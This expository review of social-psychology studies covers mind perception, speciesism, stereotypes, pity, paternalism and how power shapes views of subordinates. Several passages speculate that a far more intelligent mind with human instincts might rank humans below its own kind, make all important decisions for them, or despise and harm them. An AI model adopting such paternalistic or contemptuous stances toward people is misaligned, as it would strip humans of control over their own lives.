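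The effect on robots is real but small. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the George experiment with 429 people and then, with a slightly revised story, with 677. They also varied whether George could detect and show emotions. These are the average ratings from the larger experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7:

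| Robot | Treatment | Can feel pain | Overall mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows emotions | Kind | 2.14 | 3.58 |
| Shows emotions | Harmful | 2.73 | 3.39 |
| Shows no emotions | Kind | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Shows no emotions | Harmful | 1.57 | 2.17 |

Harm made participants slightly less sure that George could not feel pain, but it did not reliably change how much mind they saw in him overall. George's ability to show emotions made a bigger difference than what the scientist did to him. Among people who gave the same answer about pain, those who read about the abuse saw slightly less mind in him. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may first react to the harm as if George were a victim and then justify it by reminding themselves that he is a machine.

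People don't always think less of a human victim. *Virtuous victims* found, in an experiment with 803 people, that participants rated victims of wrongdoing as more moral than people to whom nothing had happened, but did not rate accident victims as more moral. This is hard to reconcile with strict typecasting, because being moral is a quality of agents.

### Attention to the body

In *More Than a Body*, Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) propose that people who focus on someone's body see that person as having less agency but more experience. Feminist writers and philosophers have argued that people who focus on a woman's body see her as a mindless object. In the paper's first experiment, 159 people saw a photograph of a student that showed either just the face or the face and upper body. They then rated the student's mental capacities relative to those of an average person, who would score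 3 out of 5. Showing the body lowered ratings of agency from 3.23 to 2.90 and raised ratings of experience from 3.38 to 3.65. The pattern was the same for male and female viewers, and for photographs of men and women.

In a later experiment, more than 500 people saw portraits of adult film actors, either clothed or naked in the same pose. Nakedness lowered ratings of the actors' agency from 3.26 to 2.92 and raised ratings of their experience from 3.18 to 3.28. The fall in agency was about three times the rise in experience, although Gray, Knobe and colleagues call the change a "redistribution" of mind.

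The researchers also tested whether people would protect someone to whom they attributed this extra experience. Participants chose tasks for a partner in another room, and some of the tasks involved uncomfortable electric shocks. The partner was an actor who received no shocks. Each participant saw a photograph of him with or without his shirt, and the experimenter asked them to give as many shocks as they judged safe. They chose an average of 13.7 shocks for the clothed partner and 8.0 for the shirtless one. The study measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, but it had only 35 participants, and the experimenter had told them to look after their partner. People with a grudge, or something to gain from the shocks, might have behaved differently.

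Gray, Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that in some earlier studies, attention to the body reduced perceived experience too. They suggest hostility as one explanation. In one brain-imaging study they cite, only men with hostile attitudes toward women showed less activity in areas involved in thinking about minds when they saw sexualized women.

People can also credit someone with feeling and still objectify them, in the sense of valuing them mainly for their use to one's own goals. A man may know that a woman feels pleasure and pain yet care about her only for what he wants from her.

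### When a weak mind goes unprotected

People protect a weaker party because of its weakness only if they believe it can feel, they notice that something is harming it, and they do not see it as a wrongdoer.

Patients in a persistent vegetative state are about as helpless as a living person can be, but this doesn't lead people to credit them with much feeling. According to *Two minds vs two philosophies*, people see even less mind in them than in the dead. Gray, Knobe and colleagues suggest that people come to see such patients as only bodies.

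People who believe that someone can feel may still not see a need for protection if they don't recognize what is happening as harm. Gray, Young and Waytz describe reporting from Yemen on the marriage of girls as young as five to older men. The people who arranged the marriages did not see the girls as suffering. They presumably knew that a child can feel pain and fear, but did not think a customary marriage caused either. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020), which reports an experiment with 253 people, also suggests that the harm has to be noticeable. Participants saw more mind in victims when pictures showed harm, but not when someone merely had bad intentions toward them.

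People may also blame the weaker party. In medieval France, people tried and hanged a pig found beside a dead child, as though an animal with very little agency could be guilty of a crime. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, ran six studies in which participants consistently thought wrongdoers deserved less moral concern. They also credited wrongdoers with less agency, the opposite of what typecasting predicts, and this partly explained the loss of concern. A weak party that does harm may therefore lose protection without being seen as any more capable.

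A mind with human social instincts would probably know that humans can feel, but it might not see them as innocent. The role people give someone can depend on who else is present. Participants in one of Gray and Wegner's experiments imagined terrorists torturing the passengers on a train, including a science teacher named David. They thought David could withstand more torture when he was traveling with a frightened orphan than with a decorated Red Cross pilot. Humans might similarly seem vulnerable next to a far more powerful mind, but guilty next to the animals they raise for slaughter.

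## How perceived intelligence affects moral concern

People think most other animals are less intelligent than they are, so how they treat animals is a rough guide to how a more intelligent being with human psychology might treat humans. Much depends on what gives a being moral standing, or makes it a moral patient. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026), a study of six cultures, points out that disputes over abortion and meat are about whose interests count.

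Some philosophers hold that a being matters morally because it can feel pain and pleasure, and others that it matters because it thinks in complex ways and leads a complex life. *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) suggests that each view builds on an intuition ordinary people share. In its experiments, whether a being could feel and whether it could think in complex ways each had a separate influence on people's judgments of its moral standing.

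Theriault and Young note that most earlier researchers had tied moral standing almost entirely to the ability to feel. They also give an example in which people have no moral concern for a machine despite its intelligence. Someone playing chess against a computer has to treat it as having goals, but if he got bored with it, he wouldn't mind taking it apart and turning it into a toaster.

If people do weigh feeling and intelligence separately, a much more intelligent being that judged as people do would care less about humans than about its equals, but it would still care about them.

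Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, add harmfulness as a third influence. They found that people gave harmful animals less moral standing, however intelligent or sensitive the animals were. They attribute this mainly to concern for human welfare. A cleverer being might similarly judge humans by the danger they posed to its own kind, and give much less moral standing to those who could still hurt it than to those too weak to threaten it.

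### Animals that people eat

Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, tested the effect of intelligence with an invented animal. They asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on a distant planet had discovered a species called trablans. Some participants read that trablans used tools and memorized patterns to get food, and the rest read that trablans failed to learn even simple rules. One of the scientists suggested hunting trablans to make the expedition's food last longer, although it already had enough. Among participants who read that trablans were intelligent, 93.5% voted against the hunt, compared with 60.7% of the others. In a follow-up, intelligence still mattered when the expedition was running out of food.

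Most people spared even the unintelligent trablans, so a more intelligent being that judged the same way might leave humans alone despite thinking them stupid. But nobody in the experiment had eaten a trablan or grown up in a society that farmed them.

People seem to see less mind in the animals they eat. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked 63 meat-eating students in Australia about 32 animals. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). Bastian and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether eating animals leads people to see less mind in them.

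In one study, 66 meat eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep after reading that one would move to another paddock and the other would go to slaughter. On average, they rated the grazing animal 4.30 out of 7 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08.

In the other experiment, 120 students rated a cow or a sheep and later wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples on the table. They then rated the animal they had not rated before. Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected to eat the meat, but barely changed (4.40 to 4.38) among those who expected to eat an apple, although they had written about meat too. Bastian and colleagues explain this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the belief.

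*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey and the slaughter experiment with 959 people and confirmed both results, though mentioning slaughter had a smaller effect than before (0.30 standard deviations against 0.40). *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) found that people more committed to eating meat saw less mind in animals after a reminder of where meat comes from, as the dissonance explanation predicts.

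Wanting to eat animals may not fully explain why people deny that they have minds. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* reports that within a week, people's memories of what they had learned about animals' minds showed signs of shifting toward denying those minds, even among people who did not eat meat. The changes in the dissonance experiments are also small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, so participants did not need to see cows as mindless to eat the meat.

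People can also accept that an animal is intelligent and then ignore it. In their second study, Piazza and Loughnan gave 143 British pork eaters the same information about pigs, tapirs or trablans, describing the animal as either cleverer or duller than a dog. Participants also read that people farmed and ate the animal, in the West, in Asia and South America, or on the distant planet. They then answered questions such as how wrong it was to eat it and how guilty they would feel. These are the average scores for moral standing, out of 100:

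| Animal | Described as clever | Described as dull | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 52.7 | 43.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapirs | 78.3 | 62.2 | 16.1 |
| Trablans | 77.2 | 54.4 | 22.8 |

Participants believed what they read and rated the clever pigs about as intelligent as the clever tapirs. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence affected moral concern for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, because only the difference for pigs was small enough to be due to chance. This conclusion goes beyond the data, because the effect of intelligence did not differ reliably among the three animals.

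Piazza and Loughnan's third study is more convincing. They told 117 pork eaters that pigs were either more or less intelligent than dogs. Some participants gave their own views, and others predicted those of John, a dog owner who loves bacon. Reading that pigs were more intelligent raised participants' own concern by 9.5 points and the concern they expected from John by 30.3. The gap between these increases was statistically reliable, and it appeared again when Piazza and Loughnan combined data from two earlier samples. The participants clearly thought the information ought to matter to a pork eater, although people may generally overestimate how easily a fact will change someone else's mind.

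This is the most discouraging of these findings for humans facing a more intelligent being with the same psychology. If that being wanted something that required harming us, proving our intelligence might change very little. It could agree that we are intelligent and harm us anyway, much as the pork eaters did with pigs.

### Putting one's own species first

People may also care less about animals simply because they belong to another species, a bias philosophers call speciesism. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate speciesism from the effect of intelligence by comparing cognitively disabled people with able chimpanzees.

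Caviola and colleagues described two levels of mental ability to 250 Americans. Individuals at the lower level acted on instinct and could not plan. Those at the higher level had some language, made simple plans and had a basic sense of right and wrong. The researchers specified that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally. They made this assumption for the experiment and do not believe it is true of any real person. Participants then chose which of two dying individuals should get the only dose of a medicine.

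| Human's level | Chimpanzee's level | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Higher | Higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Lower | Lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Lower | Higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Intelligence made some difference, but two-thirds of participants still chose a human over a chimpanzee with greater abilities. In another experiment, 253 people considered chimpanzees whose abilities scientists had raised to or above a normal human level. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities than the human, 53.3% saved the human and 28.9% saved the chimpanzee.

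Caviola and colleagues then replaced the chimpanzees with invented aliens called Atlans. When typical Atlans were as intelligent as typical humans, 55.1% of participants favored the human, 36.4% would flip a coin and 8.6% favored the Atlan. The figures were similar when most Atlans had only basic minds. When participants chose between a human and a monkey, 85.3% favored the human.

These answers all came from humans choosing whether to favor their own species. To find out what people would expect of another species, Caviola and colleagues asked 214 people what a human or an Atlan rescuer should do when everyone was equally intelligent. About 56% said a human should save a human over an Atlan. For an Atlan rescuer, 40% said it should save the Atlan over the human, and only 14% said it should save the human. If the Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72% said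 it should flip a coin.

A more intelligent being that shared this partiality would put its own kind before humans even if humans matched its intelligence, and many people would think it was right to do so.

People are also less willing to harm outsiders than to leave them unaided. In another experiment, 63.3% would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35.1% would harm an Atlan to help a human. More participants, 57%, would harm a monkey to help a human, although they rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans as about equally intelligent. Partiality alone might therefore lead a more intelligent being to neglect humans in an emergency, but not to harm them. If it put humans in a category like "animal", they would be less protected from harm.

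Adults may have learned much of their preference for humans over animals. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. When one boat held a person and the other a hundred dogs, 71% of the children chose the dogs, while 61% of the adults chose the person. Most children also chose ten pigs over one person. The researchers excluded children who failed checks that involved saving a person over ten plates or ten worms, so the remaining children were not just choosing the fuller boat.

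In their second study, Wilks and colleagues asked children and adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children again favored humans less than adults did. The researchers conclude that people probably acquire the belief in human superiority from society. But children change in many other ways as they grow up, so a difference between age groups can't establish that society is the cause. If Wilks and colleagues are right, a mind with human social instincts might not put its own kind far above others unless it learned to.

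### Whether cleverer beings could matter more

Critics of animal research have long used a thought experiment about aliens who are as far above humans as humans are above animals. In the version in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), the aliens are called Gorgons and find our artistic masterpieces as dull as a blank wall. The story is meant to make people ask whether the Gorgons could justify experimenting on us with the reasons we give for experimenting on animals. Philosophers have asked a similar question about people whose abilities technology might one day raise far above normal. They usually call a being's degree of moral standing its moral status.

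On the threshold view, all persons have equal moral status, where a person is roughly a being that can reason about what to do and answer for its actions. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to being inside a circle, since a point near the center is no more inside than a point near the edge. In 2009, Allen Buchanan applied the idea to human enhancement, arguing that even if enhanced people reasoned far better than we do, both they and we would be persons and therefore moral equals.

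In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen divides morality in a way that fits this view. A morality of humanity protects beings that can fare well or badly, including many animals. A morality of respect also protects rational agents' authority over their own lives, even when they use it unwisely. Many people seem to make a similar distinction. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) found that people thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save many animals than to harm a few humans to save many humans. If a more intelligent being applied only the morality of humanity to us, it might care about our welfare and still sacrifice some of us to benefit others.

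Jeff McMahan has challenged the threshold view by asking why differences in ability should matter so much below the line and not at all above it. If our minds place us above animals, a being whose mind exceeded ours by as much would seem to have the same claim to rank above us. Humans have drawn the line just beneath themselves, and a more intelligent being might do the same, leaving us below the line. Wherever the line falls, people with severe cognitive disabilities may end up below it, although most participants in the chimpanzee experiments still put them first.

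On the graded view, moral status rises with mental capacity and has no obvious ceiling. This avoids McMahan's question, but it seems to imply that a brilliant person matters more than a slow one, which few people would accept. A defender can reply that status rises in large steps and that all ordinary people are on the same step. This allows for a higher step, but Buchanan objects that nobody has explained what ability would put a being there. Being better at reasoning doesn't seem to be enough, since we don't give cleverer people more rights.

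Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe an ability that would give a being higher moral status than persons, because we would not have it. A mouse could not describe what makes a person special either. He infers that a higher status is probably possible because we already recognize steps from things that feel nothing to animals that feel, and from those animals to persons who reason. He concludes that we should not create beings of higher status, because in an emergency they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people. However, his inference that a higher status is possible rests on only two steps, and there may be no status above that of persons.

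Caviola and colleagues also had participants choose between two members of the same species, and the answers fell between these two views. In the experiment that included abilities above the normal human level, 51.4% saved the more capable of two humans, while 47.4% thought either choice equally right. With two chimpanzees, 61.7% saved the more capable one. In the experiment with only lower levels of ability, fewer people favored the more capable individual (32.4% for humans and 48.0% for chimpanzees). In both experiments, participants were more willing to rank chimpanzees by intelligence than humans. A being more intelligent than humans that had the same tendency might treat its own kind more or less as equals while ranking humans by intelligence.

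## Pity, paternalism and contempt toward groups judged less able

People's concern for an animal depends partly on how clever it seems and whether it seems dangerous. They judge groups of people similarly. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, reasoned that anyone who meets a stranger needs to know what the stranger intends and whether he can do it. They call these two judgments warmth and competence. A group is warm in this sense if it seems to mean well, whatever people feel toward it.

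In their stereotype content model, the two judgments combine in four ways, each with its own emotion. People admire groups that seem both warm and competent, usually their own group and the mainstream of their society. They envy groups that seem competent but cold, such as the rich. They pity groups that seem warm but incompetent, such as the elderly, and feel contempt for groups that seem neither warm nor competent, such as welfare recipients.

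The model also explains where these judgments come from. People infer competence from status, assuming that those with good jobs and money must be capable. They infer coldness from competition, because a group that gains when they lose seems unlikely to mean them well. Even very poor groups can count as competitors, since many people think of welfare payments as money taken from everyone else.

### What the surveys found

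In one of the main surveys, 148 Massachusetts students rated groups that other people had named when asked how society divides itself up. The students rated each group from 1 to 5 on traits such as "capable" and "skillful" for competence, and "sincere" and "trustworthy" for warmth. Another 55 students rated the emotions that each group aroused. Some groups, such as blue-collar workers, fell in the middle on both traits. The rest formed four clusters:

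| Typical groups | Competence | Warmth | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class, students, Christians | 3.78 | 3.79 | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Rich people, professionals, Asians | 4.29 | 3.23 | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Elderly and disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |

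The students rated homeless people about as low in competence as elderly people, and the small difference could be due to chance. They also pitied both clusters, which Fiske and colleagues had not predicted. The two clusters differed much more in how warm they seemed and how much contempt the students felt for them. People therefore seem to pity groups they see as low in competence, and to feel contempt as well if the group also seems cold.

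Status and competence correlated at 0.98 across the groups. The two scales might have been measuring the same thing, but one asked about jobs and income and the other about personal traits, and the students could have attributed wealth to luck or dishonesty instead of competence. An experiment by Russell and Fiske also suggests that status affects perceived competence. The researchers shuffled cards to decide which of two students would be the boss in a game. The students still rated bosses as more competent than subordinates, though they denied that the setup had influenced them.

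The link between competition and warmth is weaker. The correlation was −0.64 across the groups in the Massachusetts survey, but averaging each group's ratings hides disagreements among raters. When the researchers calculated it for each student separately, the average was −0.31. In later surveys covering 17 nations, it was −0.17, so perceived competition explained about 3% of the variation in warmth.

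The researchers asked participants how American society views each group, hoping for more honest answers. Men and women, and white and minority participants, mostly gave similar ratings, which suggests they were reporting a shared stereotype. But people can know a stereotype without believing it. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* (2020) notes that asking people to answer from a particular perspective can considerably affect how well a psychological measure works.

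### Help that comes with neglect

*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) extended the model from emotions to behavior. It proposed that warmth determines whether people actively help or attack a group, because an enemy's intentions call for a quick response. It also proposed that competence determines whether people cooperate with a group or ignore it, because a group without ability or resources has little to offer.

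They tested this in a telephone survey of 571 American adults, each of whom described how Americans treat four groups. These are the correlations between emotions and behavior across the twenty groups in the survey:

| Emotion | Help, protect | Attack, fight | Cooperate, associate | Exclude, demean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 0.59 | −0.35 | 0.95 | −0.69 |
| Envy | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
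| Pity | 0.51 | −0.10 | −0.48 | 0.65 |
| Contempt | −0.63 | 0.93 | −0.46 | 0.48 |

Participants thought Americans both help and exclude the groups they pity. Someone might help an old man across the street but never have coffee with him, and an institution can care for disabled people while keeping them away from everyone else. Participants thought Americans also exclude the groups they despise, and attack them as well.

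These figures describe what people believe Americans do, which may differ from what Americans actually do. In an experiment, Cuddy and colleagues described an imaginary immigrant group as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. Participants expected a warm group to receive more help and fewer attacks, regardless of its competence, and a competent group to receive more cooperation and less exclusion, regardless of its warmth. The experiment is better evidence that these judgments influence behavior, although it still relies on participants' predictions.

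Glick uses Nazi Germany to argue that pity can protect a group from violence. Public protest led the Nazis to suspend their official program of killing disabled people, whereas few Germans protested against the persecution of Jews, whom propaganda portrayed as powerful and hostile. But the disabled victims often had German families to protest for them. The Nazis also continued to kill disabled people, but less openly.

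Pity may do little to protect people when others decide whom to sacrifice. In 2010, Cikara and colleagues asked students whether it was acceptable to push one person off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Usually, 80 to 90% of people say no when they know nothing about those involved. In this study, photographs showed which groups the people belonged to, and approval reached 69% when the person on the bridge came from a group seen as less competent, a category that included both pitied and despised groups. Approval was highest, at 84%, for sacrificing someone such as a homeless person to save five ordinary Americans.

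### Homeless people and addicts in a brain scanner

Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, asked whether people see the most despised groups as less than human. They looked at the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually more active when people think about other people than about objects.

Ten Princeton students lay in a scanner and looked at 48 photographs of people from eight groups, two for each combination of high or low warmth and competence. After each photograph they chose whether it made them feel pride, envy, pity or disgust. The medial prefrontal cortex was reliably more active than at rest when they looked at groups such as athletes, rich people or disabled people, but not when they looked at homeless people or drug addicts. The photographs of homeless people and drug addicts activated the insula, and produced more activity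 in the amygdala than the other photographs did, which Harris and Fiske interpret as a sign of disgust. Another twelve students looked at objects such as a sports car and an overflowing toilet, and the medial prefrontal cortex barely responded to any of them.

The region responded somewhat to homeless people and addicts. In the part that responded to all three other kinds of group, the effect sizes were 0.50 for envied groups, 0.47 for admired ones, 0.41 for pitied ones and 0.30 for homeless people and addicts. Choosing that part because it responded to the other groups biases the comparison in their favor. Harris and Fiske counted only results that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The peak response to homeless people and addicts there missed that threshold but would have passed the more common 5% one. With only ten participants, a somewhat weaker response can easily fail to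 reach significance.

It is also hard to infer a thought from activity in a brain region. Even if thinking about people always activates this region, low activity doesn't show that someone has stopped thinking about people unless other explanations can be ruled out. Harris and Fiske say the region may have functions besides social thought. Other researchers have linked parts of it to judging how rewarding something is, so unpleasant photographs might produce less activity because they are unrewarding. A student upset by a picture of a homeless man might also think less about what the man is feeling, without believing that he feels nothing.

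Later work from the same laboratory supports part of the original finding. In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, Harris and Fiske again found reduced activity for despised groups while studying whether thinking about each person's taste in food would counteract it. In a later questionnaire, people also said they found it harder to imagine the minds of homeless people and addicts. Yet in the trolley study, the same region was active when students considered sacrificing a homeless person to save five Americans. The students may have been thinking mainly about the Americans, but the result shows that activity depends on the task as well as on who is in the picture.

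The evidence suggests that people often think less about the minds of those they despise, but it does not show that they see homeless people as objects.

### Affection for people who stay in their place

Pity can help keep a group in a lower position. In 1994, the sociologist Mary Jackman described paternalism as a form of control in which a dominant group offers affection and care to people who accept its authority. This arrangement can last a long time because the weaker group risks losing that affection if it resists, whereas open hostility would give it a reason to resist, and because the dominant group can think of itself as kind.

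Fiske and colleagues cite European colonialism and American slavery as examples. Defenders of both described non-white people as warm, simple folk who needed the guidance of a superior culture. This is infantilization, or treating adults as children. Parents normally give up their authority as a child grows up, but colonial rulers could decide for themselves whether the people they ruled were ready for independence. Saminaden and colleagues found an association between traditional peoples and children, which suggests that the image has outlasted the empires. The image did not protect enslaved people from violence, so a flattering stereotype is poor evidence that a group is treated kindly.

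Older people face a milder version of this. Americans in the surveys rated them well above the midpoint for warmth and below it for competence, and so did people in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, despite those societies' traditions of respect for age. In a 2005 experiment, Cuddy, Norton and Fiske varied how competently an elderly man behaved in a description. Participants rated him as warmer when he behaved incompetently, and competent behavior didn't raise their ratings of his competence.

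Sympathy for disabled people can also depend on whether they follow other people's advice about their own bodies. Wu and colleagues combined short stories about disabled people with photographs, varying whether the person had caused the disability, for example by ignoring a safety warning, and whether he had neglected his treatment. Participants thought less of him if he had done either.

Research on women provides some evidence that paternalism makes inequality more stable. In a 2005 study, Jost and Kay had some women read statements such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men." They then judged society to be fairer than did women who had read openly hostile statements or neither kind. People who believe society is fair have less reason to try to change it. But the study measured attitudes soon after reading, so it can't show that paternalistic statements sustain inequality for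 decades. Countries where people agree more with such statements have fewer women in powerful positions, but either could contribute to the other.

Being seen as warm may not make up for being seen as less able. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick found in 2004 that people thought a female management consultant was warmer but less competent if she had children. They were also less interested in hiring, promoting or training her, and only her perceived competence predicted those decisions.

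A far more capable mind with the same instincts might be fond of humans and look after them while making all the important decisions itself. If it were paternalistic in the way Jackman describes, humans who demanded more control over their lives would risk losing its affection.

### Animals on the same map

Sevillano and Fiske found that people also judge animals by warmth and competence:

| | Less competent | More competent |
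|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Cows, pigs, rabbits, ducks | Dogs, cats, horses |
| **Cold** | Rats, mice, snakes, lizards | Lions, tigers, bears |

People keep dogs and cats as companions, admire lions from a distance and exterminate rats, which roughly matches how they treat the corresponding human groups. Cows and pigs fit this pattern less well, because people pity them but many also eat them.

Pity toward a human group is associated with helping and excluding its members, but only weakly with attacking them. Pity protects farm animals much less, probably because people want the meat. A farmer can feel sorry for his pigs and still send them to slaughter, much as people can accept that pigs are clever and still eat pork.

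### What turns pity into contempt

People judge elderly people and welfare recipients to be about equally incompetent, but only welfare recipients attract much contempt. In the stereotype content model, the difference comes from perceived warmth, which is lower for groups that seem to be competing for resources.

Pity and contempt also differ in whether people blame the group for its situation. The psychologist Bernard Weiner and others have found that people pity those whose misfortune seems beyond their control, such as blind people and cancer patients, and feel angry at those who seem to have caused their own, such as drug addicts. The same condition can produce either reaction. People tend to pity the poor when they attribute poverty to social causes, and become angry at homeless people when they attribute homelessness to laziness or drugs. Moral typecasting would predict a similar pattern.

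Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske tested the role of competition by describing an imaginary immigrant group with either high or low status, which either shared resources with other groups or took resources from them. Participants expected people to feel the most pity for the low-status group that shared, as the model predicts. The model also predicts the most contempt for the low-status group that took resources, but participants expected that group to attract less contempt than the low-status group that shared. Participants gave fairly neutral answers about contempt, perhaps because they were reluctant to admit to it, so the experiment may have missed a real effect.

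Perceived intent is still the best single explanation of why people pity some groups they judge less able and despise others. In the surveys, warmth separates the pitied groups from the despised ones, and describing a group as cold made people expect more attacks on it. Competition for resources seems to reduce pity, but it may not produce contempt unless people also blame the group for its condition. A far more capable mind that reacted the same way would have more reason to despise humans if it thought we were using resources it needed, or if it blamed us for problems we had caused ourselves, such as war. It would not necessarily despise us for being slow or foolish.

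## How holding power changes the view of subordinates

Pity and contempt are reactions to what someone seems to be like. A manager may also stop thinking about an employee's feelings because of her position of power, even if she has no strong opinion of him. Psychologists usually define power as having more control than someone else over things they both value, such as money or promotions.

In *Controlling other people*, Fiske (1993) argued that powerful people pay less attention to those under them and so rely more on stereotypes. An assistant whose raise depends on his boss has good reason to learn what puts her in a bad mood, while she can get what she wants without knowing much about him. Fiske added that the boss may have too many people and decisions to deal with, and that if she has a strong need to dominate, she may not want to know more. Stereotyping also helps keep her in charge.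 If she assumes that people like her assistant lack ambition, for example, she is unlikely to promote him.

### Seeing things from someone else's position

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked people to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Some drew it as if reading it themselves, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. People who had been made to feel powerful did this more often than people who had been made to feel powerless.

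Researchers often create these feelings with a writing task. In another of the 2006 experiments, 42 students wrote about a time when either they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended. The colleague wrote to the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had written about having power rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend at 3.74 on average, compared with 4.84 among the others. They apparently found it harder to set aside knowledge that the friend didn't have.

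The effect disappeared when Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, about seventy times as many as in the original. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in 2006. The effect was no larger among participants who wrote longer accounts of having or lacking power, and so presumably took the task more seriously.

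The drawing task has replicated little better. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran versions online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means power made no difference, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. That range is compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

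These failures show that writing about power for a few minutes probably does not make people worse at taking another person's perspective. Running a company for twenty years might still do so, but the 2006 experiments are no longer good evidence that it does.

### Listening to a stranger's troubles

A powerful person could fail to notice that someone is suffering, or could understand it and not be moved. Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) tried to distinguish the two in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They had 118 students complete a questionnaire on how much power they generally had in their relationships, with items such as "If I want to, I get to make the decisions." They then put the students in same-sex pairs of strangers. Each student spent about five minutes describing something from the past five years that had caused them great pain, while the other listened.

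Listeners who felt they had little power became more distressed the more distressed the speaker was (a slope of 0.36, where 0 would mean no connection), but listeners who felt powerful did not (−0.02). Compassion followed the same pattern, with a slope of 0.31 for listeners who felt they had little power and −0.19 for those who felt powerful, though the latter was not reliably different from zero. Milder stories do not explain the difference, because outside raters judged the stories told to the powerful listeners to be more intense.

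The more powerful half of the listeners judged how upset the speaker was about as accurately as the less powerful half. Their ratings correlated with the speaker's own at 0.22 and 0.24, respectively. But the more powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the speaker, and once the researchers accounted for this, the less powerful listeners no longer showed more distress and compassion. Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that powerful people respond less to others' distress because they care less about forming a connection.

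That explanation fits the data, but the students reported their interest in friendship only after the conversations. Being moved by a story might make a listener want to befriend the speaker, so the lack of interest could be a result of the weaker emotional response rather than its cause. Both groups also judged the speaker's distress poorly, so it is hard to tell whether one was worse than the other.

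The students in each pair also had no power over each other. The questionnaire measured a general sense of influence, and people who have it may differ in many other ways, such as being more confident or cheerful. Van Kleef and colleagues cite earlier research in which its scores matched people's actual rank, but a correlation in one sample of students can't show that giving someone power makes them less compassionate.

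### People as means to an end

A boss who depends less on her employees may still take a close interest in the ones she can use. *Power and the Objectification of Social Targets* (Gruenfeld, Inesi and colleagues, 2008) reports six studies in which people with power were drawn to others more for their usefulness, whatever their other qualities. This kind of objectification doesn't require interest in the person's body. The effect was linked to having a goal in mind. An executive with a deadline, for instance, might seek out the employee who can finish the report and ignore one whose company she normally enjoys.

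In one study, participants described either someone who worked under them or a colleague of equal rank. Those who described a subordinate agreed more with statements such as "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her."

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, noticed that this comparison left out people who were describing their boss. They added that group and ran the study twice, with about 450 people each time, registering their plan for the second sample in advance. These are the average objectification scores, from 1 to 7:

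| Person described | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.54 | 4.43 |
| Colleague of equal rank | 3.93 | 3.81 |
| Boss | 4.43 | 4.55 |

The original result held up well, but people objectified their bosses as much as their subordinates. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship at work makes people think about what they can get out of it, such as labor for the boss and a salary for the employee. An employee might also agree with the scale's statement that his boss is important to him because she helps him reach his goals, without regarding her as a mere tool, so the scale may partly measure what the relationship is for. The other studies by Gruenfeld and colleagues used different measures and did find a difference between people with more power and people with less.

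Schaerer and colleagues reviewed 399 studies of power and found that 64% compared only high power with low power, with no control group. Such studies can't show whether people changed because they had power, because they lacked it, or both. Researchers nonetheless attributed the results to high power in more than half of these studies, and to low power in only 6%.

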